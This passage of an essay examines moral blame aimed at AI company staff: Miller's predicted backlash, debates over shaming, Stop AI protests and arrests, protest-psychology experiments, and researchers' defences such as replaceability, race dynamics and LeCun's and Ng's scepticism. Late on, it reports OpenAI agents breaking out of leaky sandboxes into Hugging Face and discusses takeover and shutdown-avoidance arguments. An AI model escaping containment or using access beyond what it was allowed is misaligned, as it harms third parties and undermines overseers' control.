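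In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), an entry in an essay contest on when AGI will arrive, Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, argued that forecasters had ignored the public's capacity for moral outrage. Lost jobs, sexual uses of AI or a spectacular act of violence could set it off. He expected people would then see AI researchers as morally tainted rather than merely unfashionable. Friends would drop them, spouses would leave and landlords would refuse to rent to them. Most would move to cybersecurity, computer games or cryptocurrency, where they could earn good money without the shame.

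Miller thought that investors and suppliers would also withdraw, and that laws would follow. His examples were chemical weapons, which governments banned after the horrors of the First World War, and human cloning, which they restricted after it became stigmatized in the 1990s.

Miller thought AI researchers were especially vulnerable to disapproval because they were used to admiration. People who study the genetics of behaviour, or differences in intelligence, have faced hostility for decades, and those who remain in such fields tend to be stubborn and thick-skinned. But this comparison also counts against his argument, because if disapproval drives out the most sensitive researchers, AI is left to people who care less about being disapproved of. This is Alexander's objection applied to individuals instead of companies.

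The 2023 essay took no position on whether a backlash would be good, but Miller called for one in a later online discussion about how plainly to talk about AI danger. He argued that people who say the industry is endangering everybody's children, but won't call anyone in it wicked, sound as though they don't believe their own claim. He wanted advocates to denounce AI company staff, including those in safety jobs, and shun them until they felt intense shame. Advocates would then offer to accept them back if they quit and told the public what they had seen.

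The point about sincerity holds for onlookers, who judge how serious a warning is partly by how the person giving it behaves. It gives little indication of how the accused will respond.

One opponent in the discussion said that stigma works only on people who can't walk away. He thought a meat-eater would ignore a militant vegan who called him a murderer, but might be persuaded by a friendly one who explained how she gave up meat. Calling a person evil also forces bystanders to decide whether the accused is wicked or the accuser is unreasonable. A movement with 90% of the public behind it can win that contest, but one with 1% will probably lose it, along with credibility it needs to grow.

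Miller replied that stigma had been central to the campaigns against slavery and landmines, and that police would never enforce a ban on superintelligence unless they thought it was morally right. He added that most people were already worried about AI and only needed to discover that they were the majority. His opponent recalled a survey in which 55 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and only 12 percent disagreed. The opponent conceded that the question was more complicated than he had thought, but still recommended accusing chief executives and leaving ordinary researchers alone.

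Another participant found a weakness in the comparison with vegans. Almost everybody eats meat, so a vegan who talks of murder accuses nearly the whole audience. Hardly anyone builds frontier AI, so the public is easier to win over. But researchers under attack would find sympathy mainly among their colleagues, and it is not obvious that this would make them reconsider.

### Blaming the work or the person

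Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained as a physicist, expects personal blame to fail with most capabilities researchers. He describes an advocate who says to one of them, "Screw you for hastening the apocalypse." The researcher tells the advocate to go away, and becomes more inclined to ignore a better argument later because he thinks he has already heard the case and that it was stupid.

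Byrnes therefore recommends patient teaching and good-faith argument. He accepts more directness with people who are already convinced of the danger, and he suggests that this is why one blunt conversation on the Discord server of EleutherAI, an open-source AI group, went well.

Among advocates' writing on tactics, Byrnes's advice comes closest to predicting that blame hardens researchers' views. In his example, the rebuke makes the researcher less willing to consider evidence and lowers his opinion of the person who delivered it. Byrnes offers no data, and a successful conversation with someone who already agreed is weak evidence about people who don't. The advice is also difficult to follow in public, because an advocate can't adjust a placard's wording for each reader as she can adjust her tone with a friend.

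A participant in the discussion with Miller proposed another limit: condemning the work but not the person's character. Under this rule, an advocate may tell a researcher that his work is evil, that his company has an evil goal, or even that he will be responsible for killing everyone if he ignores expert warnings, but not that he is evil. A researcher can come to doubt one project, then look for a different team, then leave, but he can't partly agree that he is evil. Calling him evil also makes it harder for his colleagues to negotiate as a group.

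Miller answered that safety advocates had tried friendly communication with AI developers for a decade and it hadn't worked. He said capabilities were still advancing faster than safety, and high salaries were helping people ignore their doubts. He thought it better to polarise the dispute while advocates still had some influence. Another participant, who had joined protests outside the companies, was willing to call the work an atrocity and to see the law punish it, but would not call most of the staff evil. He argued that people can do something terrible in one setting without being the kind of person who would do it anywhere.

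The distinction is sound, and it matches the earlier one between responsibility for a harm and blame for it. But the accused may not notice it. The rule permits "You will be responsible for killing everyone", and few people would hear that as a comment on their work alone.

In the same discussion, a capabilities researcher at Anthropic suggested that critics reserve moral condemnation for particular acts, such as a company breaking a commitment or a person making cowardly public statements that don't reflect what he believes. This would let the accused check whether the accusation is true without first settling how dangerous AI is. Critics who think the work itself is the main wrong will find this approach far too lenient.

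Some participants in the discussion then began to debate whether Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, was really evil, and one of them hinted that staff at AI companies resembled him. An alignment researcher at OpenAI objected. Many members of his extended family had died in the Holocaust, and he said the thread did not motivate him to talk to people who held such views. He also said he worked on alignment because he took the risks of AI very seriously.

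He clearly rejected the accusers but still accepted the risk arguments. By Byrnes's rule, an advocate could be blunt with him because he already believed in the danger, but that belief did not make him any more receptive to a comparison with Eichmann.

### Blocked doors and hunger strikes

Since 2025, some opponents of AI companies have moved from arguing about blame to blocking office entrances. The most persistent group is Stop AI, which wants the government to ban AGI permanently. On 22 February 2025, its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business*, OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When they refused, the officers cited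 them and cut the chain. Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three arrests and a demand that the company shut down.

The announcement contained a second accusation, that somebody had killed Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of misusing copyrighted material. The city's medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide. Stop AI (2025) invited people to a "legal protest" under the slogan "Justice For Suchir!", and 72 registered. An employee who believed that AI might be catastrophic, and who had known Balaji or trusted the examiner, had a strong reason to stay away from this protest. It was on a Saturday afternoon, though, so there can't have been many employees in the building to see it.

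A jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a protester in her late sixties, of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. When she reported to jail in 2026, supporters called her the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". She is believed to be the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI, according to Note's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message for OpenAI*. Her message to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta was "Regain your humanity". Police had also arrested Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, outside OpenAI again while he was awaiting trial. A judge had ordered him to stay away, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. A month earlier, a member of the group's defence team had walked on stage during a public interview with Sam Altman and served him with a subpoena.

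Two hunger strikes in September 2025 put pressure on the companies without blocking anyone's way to work. Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and called on its managers, directors and employees to stop. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind in London, made a more modest demand. He asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. Hassabis could accept that demand without admitting that his staff were doing wrong. The demand also addressed Alexander's worry about the careful companies, since DeepMind would have to stop only if its rivals did too.

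The threat of violence made it harder for staff to see protesters only as critics. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack them, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). Analytics Insight's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco office after activist threat raises alarm* reported that the man had written hours earlier that he no longer had any formal role with Stop AI. Police had not confirmed an arrest at that point. OpenAI's internal communications team sent employees three pictures of him, and the company told them to remove their badges when they left and avoid wearing its logo.

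Instructions like these probably made some employees more afraid of the people outside. This is an inference from the instructions, since accounts of the lockdown don't describe what staff thought of protesters before or after it. Employees could also have feared one man and still thought his former friends were right about AI.

On 10 April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb Altman's house. Police accused Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, who allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters and tried to break its glass doors with a chair. Stop AI and a separate group, Pause AI, condemned the attack and said he had never been a member of either, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

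### Chants addressed to staff, and to everyone else

Some protesters addressed employees directly. At a protest outside OpenAI over its contract with the military, demonstrators chanted "Quit your job!" and chalked it on the street. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported that the idea of employees being "complicit in something bad" ran throughout the event. But the protest wasn't mainly about loss of control. One demonstrator, who worked for a climate nonprofit, talked about data centres' water and electricity use. An engineer who disagreed with the protesters about military work could have rejected the chant without considering the risk arguments.

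Stop the AI Race, a group Trazzi helps organise, made a more specific demand in March 2026. According to Futurism, nearly 200 people gathered outside Anthropic and asked Amodei to commit publicly to pausing AI development. Trazzi told reporters that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself might cause human extinction, and that the companies' chief executives admitted the risk was real.

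Two protests took place outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) reported a crowd of around a hundred in the rain, and other reporters counted slightly more. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* described a first rally whose speakers included former Anthropic and OpenAI researchers. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human involvement. At noon Stop AI took over, and some of its members sat down in front of the doors. The building's owner asked the police to remove them, and officers arrested four people, took them to a station and gave them citations. Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026) reported that Reichstadter was among the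 four.

Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, told reporters that "the companies are the problem" and that Anthropic should lobby governments for a complete ban. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, said that only a comic-book villain would want to automate AI research in this way. These were harsh criticisms of a plan and the firms pursuing it, and the crowd's slogans were milder. Africanews' *US* (2026) recorded "ASI is not a race, build it at a human pace" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) and signs that said "RSI - Really stupid idea". Most of these statements came close to following the rule of condemning the work but not the workers' character, whether or not anyone intended this.

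Katja Grace, who four years earlier had listed public reproof among the ways to slow AI, was also there. She told KTVU, without accusing anyone, that giving AI systems more power is very dangerous because people can't tell what the systems want.

One of the protest's speakers doubted that it would influence Anthropic's staff. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal who also works with the nonprofit Evitable, said some of them had "really drunk the Kool-Aid", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. He meant that they had become too willing to accept the company's approach. His remark is an impression, and it is also insulting, so an Anthropic employee who read it might reasonably conclude that the speakers had given up on persuading her.

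Anthropic had already conceded much of the protesters' case in the prospectus for its share sale, where it acknowledged that letting AI systems design their next generations without supervision would not be safe. An Anthropic employee who hardened in response to the rally and decided that loss of control was a fantasy would be contradicting the company's warning to investors. She could more easily say that the danger is real and that Anthropic is handling it better than others would.

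A protest in New York on the same day had little to do with this. At least four people were arrested at the Nasdaq exchange, where activists complained that ordinary workers' pension funds would bear the losses when the AI boom ended (Wilkins, 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*). They also objected to the US military's use of Anthropic's Claude model.

The record so far supports part of Alexander's forecast. The best-known protests have taken place outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the three companies he said would suffer most. But the record doesn't show that shame slowed any of them. Eleven days after the rally, Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in pretraining a new model, but the summer's security incidents had given the company other reasons to delay.

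Miller's prediction that funding would disappear has not come true yet. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.7 trillion on the day of the protest. But Miller was writing about the period to 2043, and about a much larger public backlash than a protest by a hundred people.

### What experiments on protest have found

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on how extreme protest affects support for a movement. It defines extreme protest as actions that seem harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. Participants learned about a protest for a cause such as animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump or opposition to abortion. The protest used either milder tactics or more extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In all six experiments, people who learned of the more extreme tactics supported the movement less, and in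 five they also supported its central cause less. Their previous opinions made little difference.

The researchers traced the effect to identification, or how far participants saw the protesters as people like themselves. In the last three experiments, the results fitted a sequence in which people judged the extreme actions immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement, and then identified with it less. The dilemma in the paper's title arises because earlier research had found that the same actions can attract attention and put pressure on institutions. Stop AI's blockades made the news, but judging by these results, they probably also lost the group some sympathy.

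The drop in support for the cause is the finding most relevant to hardening, because it suggests that dislike of a messenger can spread to the message. But people can support a cause less without changing their belief about the danger. Someone annoyed by animal-rights protesters may care less about banning cosmetics tests and still think the tests hurt rabbits. Likewise, an annoyed bystander outside OpenAI might become less supportive of a ban on AGI without changing his estimate of the risk. The experiments would need to ask people about the danger itself to tell whether their beliefs had changed too.

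An extreme group may also help moderate groups in the same movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, using two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. One was about animal rights, and the other, which was preregistered, was about climate change. They kept the description of the moderate group the same and varied whether the movement also had a radical group. Participants supported the moderate group more when it did. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but radical demands alone did not. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with them more.

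The two papers are compatible, since one measured support for a movement that uses extreme tactics and the other measured support for a separate, milder group within it. Together they suggest that the sit-in on 19 November could have hurt Stop AI and helped the speakers at the earlier rally, provided people could tell the two apart. The researchers described the groups clearly in their experiments, whereas television viewers saw four people in handcuffs on the pavement outside one company. People also confused Pause AI with Stop AI after the attack on Altman's house, which is a reason to expect a smaller benefit outside the laboratory.

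None of the participants in these studies was the target of the protest. They had no salary at stake, no colleagues to defend and no protesters to step over on the way to work. An engineer at Anthropic has all of these reasons to identify with the company, so she might react more strongly than they did. She might also react less, because she already knows the subject and doesn't need protesters to tell her what to think about it. Some of the protesters used to do her job. If identification matters as much as Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found, Coxon may have a better chance of persuading her than a stranger blocking the door. Experiments in which people are blamed for their own conduct match her position more closely than either of these studies.

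But the researchers tested roughly the right people for much of what the protesters were trying to do. The speakers outside Anthropic wanted the public to demand regulation from the new Congress, and most voters will never work at an AI company or know anyone who does.

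## How machine-learning researchers answer the charge

Researchers who reject the charge differ in how much of it they concede. Some accept that AI could be catastrophic but say that refusing to work on it would change nothing or make matters worse. Others don't expect a catastrophe. Investors, more often than researchers, add that slowing AI down would itself kill people. Many of those who answer the charge also comment on their critics' character and motives.

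### Someone else would do it

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems like ChatGPT, said he regretted his life's work and feared that bad actors would misuse AI. Fortune (2023) quoted him telling the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". His calling it an excuse suggests that he didn't find it very consoling.

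The replaceability claim is that if one person refuses a job, someone about as able will take it, so refusing changes little. This is partly a factual claim, and the useful comparison is with the person the company would hire instead. If an engineer brings dangerous AI forward by 2 days a year and the runner-up for her job would bring it forward by 1.8, her choice accounts for 0.2 days. Suppose a star researcher brings it forward by 30 days a year and the best available substitute by 10. The star's choice accounts for 20 days, a hundred times as much, although the company fills the post in both cases.

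Replaceability is therefore a good answer for many ordinary employees but a poor one for the few people whose work matters most. Pay roughly indicates who belongs to which group, because a company has little reason to pay someone millions if the next applicant would do nearly as well for an ordinary salary. But companies also bid against one another for the same people, and a researcher who is paid a fortune because hiring her takes her from a rival may add much less to the field as a whole than her pay suggests.

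If the replacement comes from another frontier company, that company has to hire someone too, and so on until somebody joins from outside the field or a post stays empty. A refusal usually deprives the field of one person at the end of this chain, who may be much less able than the person who refused. The field loses more if hardly anyone outside it can do the work.

Hinton's case shows how much the defence that somebody else would have done the work depends on timing. Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, answered questions on Reddit on 15 May 2014. In the extracts in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he recalled that until 2013 the main computer-vision conferences had rarely accepted papers on the neural networks he worked on. Probably few people were waiting to take Hinton's place in a field with so little prestige. But LeCun also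 put the recent success of neural networks down largely to bigger datasets and faster computers, which would have arrived without Hinton. Somebody else probably would have done Hinton's work, but later, and that delay matters because the argument that capabilities work does harm is about time. Hinton has a better defence in what he knew, since for most of his career hardly anyone expected dangerous AI soon.

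Replaceability is also partly a moral claim. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job helping to develop them. If George refuses, the job will go to a keener man who will work faster. Someone who only counts consequences will tell George to accept. Williams objected that this treats George's conviction as one more quantity to add up and not as part of who he is.

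A capabilities researcher who calls herself replaceable relies on the same weighing of consequences. If her facts are right, her choice does little harm, or even some good, but that doesn't show that she may take part. Someone with George's convictions would still refuse.

### The wrong people would win

The race argument is that if careful developers slow down or resign, less careful ones will lead. Dario Amodei, who worked on early GPT models before he co-founded Anthropic, still makes it. In a CNN interview in September 2026, he said that if the industry went too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology" and the chance of disaster would be very high. In the same interview, summarised in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he renewed his call for slower development and said he agreed with Jacob Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei uses the race argument to limit how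 far a careful company should slow down, while other people use it to justify full speed.

The argument that a careful company should build superintelligence before a reckless rival does depends on what happens after one of them succeeds. Suppose the careful company would run a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and the rival would run a 20 percent risk. If only the first system's risk matters, perhaps because a safe superintelligence can protect people from a later, unsafe one, the careful company halves the risk by building first. If the rival builds its own system anyway and nothing protects people from it, humanity has to survive both projects. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, so the careful company has raised the total risk from 20 to 28 percent. Competition may also make the rival hurry. If that raises the rival's risk to 25 percent, the total is 32.5 percent.

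In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that he feels worse about the present AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. But he adds that anyone trying this thought experiment has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. A world without Anthropic might be safer than it looks if they were advising governments or working for independent safety groups, but perhaps not if they were working for OpenAI.

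The race argument also depends on rivals who won't stop, but by the autumn of 2026 the heads of several rival companies had said they wanted to slow down. The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* listed Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis among the supporters of Amodei's proposal to pace development. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic, wrote that he hoped the industry could "come together" to do it. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who said he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established".

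These statements weaken the race argument considerably, at least between American companies. In the game that Katja Grace used to analyse AI races, each developer does best by copying the other when risk is in a middle range, and people who say "we will if you will" seem to think they are in that range. But they can say this without committing to anything. Donald Trump rejected new controls and argued that casting doubt on AI development could help China. In July, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). A company that wants to stop with its rivals has no reliable way to check that they have stopped.

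Carlsmith also considers the argument that each company should behave as it wants all companies to behave, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and therefore stop. He answers that some developers say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so restraint by Anthropic wouldn't lead them to hold back. That seems right about those developers, but staff at almost any company can say the same about another company, and they are seldom the best judges of which company is the careful one.

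The race argument is weaker still for an individual employee. One engineer's resignation won't give the lead to a reckless company unless the two companies are nearly level or many of her colleagues leave with her. She also can't rely fully on both the race argument and the claim that she is replaceable. If someone just as good would take her job, her resignation wouldn't slow her company down, so it wouldn't help the rival. If her resignation would help the rival, she isn't replaceable, and she has to defend the speed her work adds.

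### Doing more good inside

Carlsmith joined Anthropic mainly because he might influence how the transition to advanced AI goes. He argues that frontier companies can do some useful things that outsiders can't, or can't do as well. They can run alignment research on the newest models and publish it, show the public how models misbehave, set an example for the industry, and support regulation with evidence that only they have. He thinks, though he isn't sure, that Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things and that this good currently outweighs its part in speeding up the race.

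He also doesn't think the answer settles whether he should work there. He writes in a footnote that someone who joins an organisation should expect by default to strengthen whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful one will usually do harm. A particular job can be an exception if it pushes in a better direction than the organisation as a whole. He knows safety researchers at companies he considers worse than Anthropic, and thinks some of them are right to be there.

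The essay is unusual in how much of the charge he accepts. He puts the probability that this technology will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He knows of no company with an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He doesn't think the benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk, and says the only viable justification for building it is that someone else might do so anyway. His example of a bad justification of this kind is that other people will build it, "and I want to be part of the action".

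One reader said Carlsmith's essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and claimed that he knew "deep down" that taking the job was unconscionable. Another thought Carlsmith and the first reader disagreed about how strong the objections and replies were. The second view is more plausible, since Carlsmith listed the objections himself and there is no sign that he was hiding a different conclusion. The first reader made a more useful point in saying that Carlsmith could have worked toward an international treaty as a lobbyist or diplomat. Carlsmith says that if he leaves, it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain how he had compared the options.

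Influence from inside depends on the company's willingness to act on what its staff tell it, even when this costs money. Carlsmith is wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. He can imagine a time when it ought to drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. A commenter asked whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried to withdraw. The commenter noted that as of November 2024 a trust independent of investors controlled three of the five board seats, although a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change this arrangement.

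It also depends on the employee staying independent of the company. Before Carlsmith joined Anthropic, the two agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He plans to manage his finances so that he can afford to leave, and would treat an unexpected loss of freedom to write as a strong reason to do so. A new engineer is unlikely to have negotiated a similar agreement.

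This answer suits capabilities researchers less well than it suits Carlsmith, whose job is to shape how a model behaves. An engineer who makes pretraining more efficient mostly strengthens what the company is already doing, so she needs to have influence beyond that work, and enough of it to outweigh the work itself. Coxon did pretraining research, and he probably had more effect by leaving than most of his former colleagues have had by staying. NDTV reported that his resignation post received more than 150 million views, and Amodei had to answer it on television. Coxon's time inside the companies gave the post its authority, but an engineer can't take a job at a frontier company counting on her resignation to go viral.

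### The danger is remote, or preventable

The best-known machine-learning researchers who deny the danger itself are LeCun and Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and was later chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu. Both denied it years before advocates began arguing publicly, around 2022, about whether to shame such researchers.

During the Reddit session in May 2014, someone asked LeCun whether the work on friendly AI promoted by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI was premature. LeCun said researchers were still "very, very far" from machines intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence. But he called it a problem "we have to take very seriously", as people had done with biotechnology and nuclear technology.

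By February 2015, Ng had said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said the problem might matter in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to work on it productively now. The interview is in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, and Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) listed it on 27 February. A year later, according to Fortune (2016), he said he didn't object to other people forming committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it". In 2019 he was still saying that general intelligence might take hundreds or thousands of years, according to Stanford News' *Stanford’s Robot Makers*.

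Blame can't easily explain these first dismissals. The newspaper warnings at the time came from people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and they were about the technology rather than the researchers. A friend or student may have privately accused either of the two researchers who dismissed the warnings of endangering the world, but neither mentioned this when explaining why. Both gave the ordinary reason that such machines were a long way off.

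LeCun soon added an argument about design. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a Facebook post in which he said that a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes" and a total disregard for safety. He compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. In a question-and-answer session on Quora, he said a catastrophe wasn't impossible but that "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen" (City A.M., *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat*). In April 2017 he was still saying that human-level AI was decades away (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*).

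Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, agreed in his reply that the danger was probably decades off and said that he and others had always said so. He disagreed about what the danger is. LeCun had written as though a machine would have to be designed to be malevolent, but Muehlhauser was worried about a machine that harms people incidentally while pursuing an ordinary goal. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out that a system that optimises some quantities and ignores others will often push the ignored ones to extremes. If people care about one of those, they get what they asked for but lose something else they wanted.

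The subtitle of *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) gives another reason: AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and no resulting impulse to dominate others. In 2023 LeCun told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines", as Digital Trends reported. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings ambition. It doesn't answer the argument that a program planning toward a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever the goal is, since that argument doesn't depend on instincts. LeCun can still reply that engineers choose the goals and can build in limits, which returns to his claim that only very careless people would fail to do so.

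By 2026 there was some evidence about how careful people are. In Forlini's (2026) interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun discussed the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July. He said that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do, that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed", and that the incidents were "totally preventable". He may well be right on every point. Engineers know how to fix bad containment, and the break-in doesn't prove that the agents wanted to escape.

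But this explanation fits badly with his reassurance ten years earlier, when he said that a disaster would require stupid mistakes. He now says that one of the world's leading AI companies made some. A sceptic can answer that an embarrassing security failure is a long way from the end of humanity, and that companies learn from failures. The disagreement is then about whether they will learn quickly enough as the systems get more capable, and LeCun's argument about instincts has no bearing on that.

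LeCun's central reason has hardly changed since 2016, but his description of the people who disagree with him has. He went from calling the problem one to take very seriously to comparing fears of human extinction to an "apocalyptic cult", according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. In 2026 he told Forlini that followers of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has promoted work on AI risk, suffered from "paranoia". This change may be a sign of hardening. He could also have become surer of his technical views, since he told TIME that large language models would soon hit a dead end, or have come to think his opponents were more extreme.

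Ng's reasons have changed more. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (31 October 2023) reported that he found the talk of extinction vastly exaggerated. By September 2026, he was accusing the industry of stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation, in an interview reported in NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, notes that Ng had told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023. Ng now accepts that AI poses risks, for example in cybersecurity, but regards them as "practical engineering problems".

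In the reported remarks from 2026, Ng no longer says that general intelligence is centuries away. That claim now looks much weaker, which may be why he talks less about dates and more about motives. A simpler possible explanation is that the people giving the warnings changed. In 2015 the most prominent warnings came from people who didn't run frontier AI companies, such as Hawking, whom nobody could accuse of lobbying for rules to hurt his competitors. In 2023 the people giving warnings included Altman, whom Ng had taught at Stanford and whose company stood to gain or lose a great deal from regulation. Ng could have changed his argument for that reason even if nobody had blamed him.

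### The lives that delay would cost

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Marc Andreessen directed the accusation at those who would slow AI down. He wrote that doing so "will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk" among the names for what he considers a long campaign to demoralise society. Andreessen, who is not an AI researcher, co-wrote an early web browser and is now a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies.

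Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that began in 2022 and wants people to develop AI as fast as they can. Its best-known founder wrote as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon. Verdon is a physicist who had researched quantum machine learning at Google, but by then he was running a start-up that designs AI hardware. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery is a more careful version of the same case. Prominent machine-learning researchers make the counter-charge less often, although Ng complains that talk of extinction may keep society from getting the full benefit of AI.

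The earlier numerical example can also account for the deaths that occur during a delay. If each day of haste adds 0.001 percentage points of risk, it causes 80,000 expected deaths, compared with the 170,000 deaths that happen every day anyway. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that superintelligence is unsafe, and let *s* be the share of those daily deaths it would prevent if it were safe. Each day gained then saves 170,000 × 0.9 × *s* expected lives, or 153,000 × *s*.

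If *r* is the probability of catastrophe that each day of haste adds, then counting only people now alive, haste does net good when

153,000 × *s* > 8,000,000,000 × *r*.

| Share of deaths that safe AI would prevent | Expected lives saved per day gained | Haste does net good if arriving a year sooner adds less than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 153,000 | 0.70 percentage points of risk |
| 50% | 76,500 | 0.35 points |
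| 10% | 15,300 | 0.07 points |
| 1% | 1,530 | 0.007 points |

The example's 0.001 points a day is about 0.37 points a year. On that assumption, the harm from delay outweighs the risk if superintelligence would prevent more than about 52 percent of all deaths. If it would cure cancer and little else, the risk is several times greater than the harm from delay.

These figures treat every death as equally bad, which favours haste. Most people who die each day are old, while a catastrophe would also kill children. Suppose AI cures diseases without stopping ageing, so that the average person it saves gains 15 years, while the average person alive today has 45 years left. Each person killed in a catastrophe then loses three times as many years as each person AI saves would gain, so saving all 153,000 people a day is equivalent to preventing 51,000 deaths in a catastrophe. That is less than 80,000,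 so on the example's assumptions haste does harm even if AI prevents every death from disease and old age that it can postpone. If AI stopped ageing, this correction would not apply, because the people it saved and the people it killed would have had equally long lives ahead of them.

Counting future generations makes a larger difference. If their loss would be nine times as bad as the loss of everybody now alive, the total loss is ten times as large and every threshold in the table falls to a tenth of its value. Most of those future people would lose nothing from a one-year delay, since they will be born after AI has arrived either way.

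Carlsmith thinks the case for haste probably fails even for someone entirely selfish, because a delay of at least a few years would improve safety enough to be worth it. His view depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe. About 62 million people die in a year. A year's delay that cut the risk by 1 percentage point would save 80 million expected lives, more than AI could save by preventing all of those deaths. A year's delay that cut it by only a tenth of a point would save 8 million, which the benefits of AI might easily exceed. Nobody has measured how much a year's delay would improve safety, so neither Andreessen nor his opponents can claim that the arithmetic supports them.

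Andreessen's accusation that delaying AI is murder doesn't protect capabilities researchers from the charge, because the same way of assigning responsibility applies to them. Someone who supports a six-month pause and a capabilities researcher each contribute a tiny amount to a change in the pace of AI whose effects are uncertain. The pause supporter acts for what she believes is everyone's safety, and the researcher may also believe she is saving lives. If the supporter is a murderer, it is hard to see why the researcher isn't one whenever her estimate of the risk turns out to be wrong.

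### Complaints about the accusers

Researchers have long suspected that the people who warn about AI don't understand it. The full headline of a 2015 interview with Ng described it as the case against killer robots "from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence", implying that the people who worried about AI did not work on it. In 2014 LeCun advised Reddit users to ask anyone who claimed to have a solution to general intelligence what error rate they got on standard image-recognition tests. He was talking about people who exaggerate what AI can do, but he too was judging who had the standing to speak by their technical work.

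The complaint had some basis when the best-known people worried about AI were a physicist and an entrepreneur. It became much harder to make in 2023, when Hinton himself told an interviewer that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable". LeCun now makes a version of it against the AI companies, saying that many of them lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini points out that an OpenAI safety researcher had made the same criticism that week and considered this lack of understanding one of the main reasons why AI might do great harm. LeCun is instead reassured by the companies' incompetence, because he thinks it means the agents aren't to blame.

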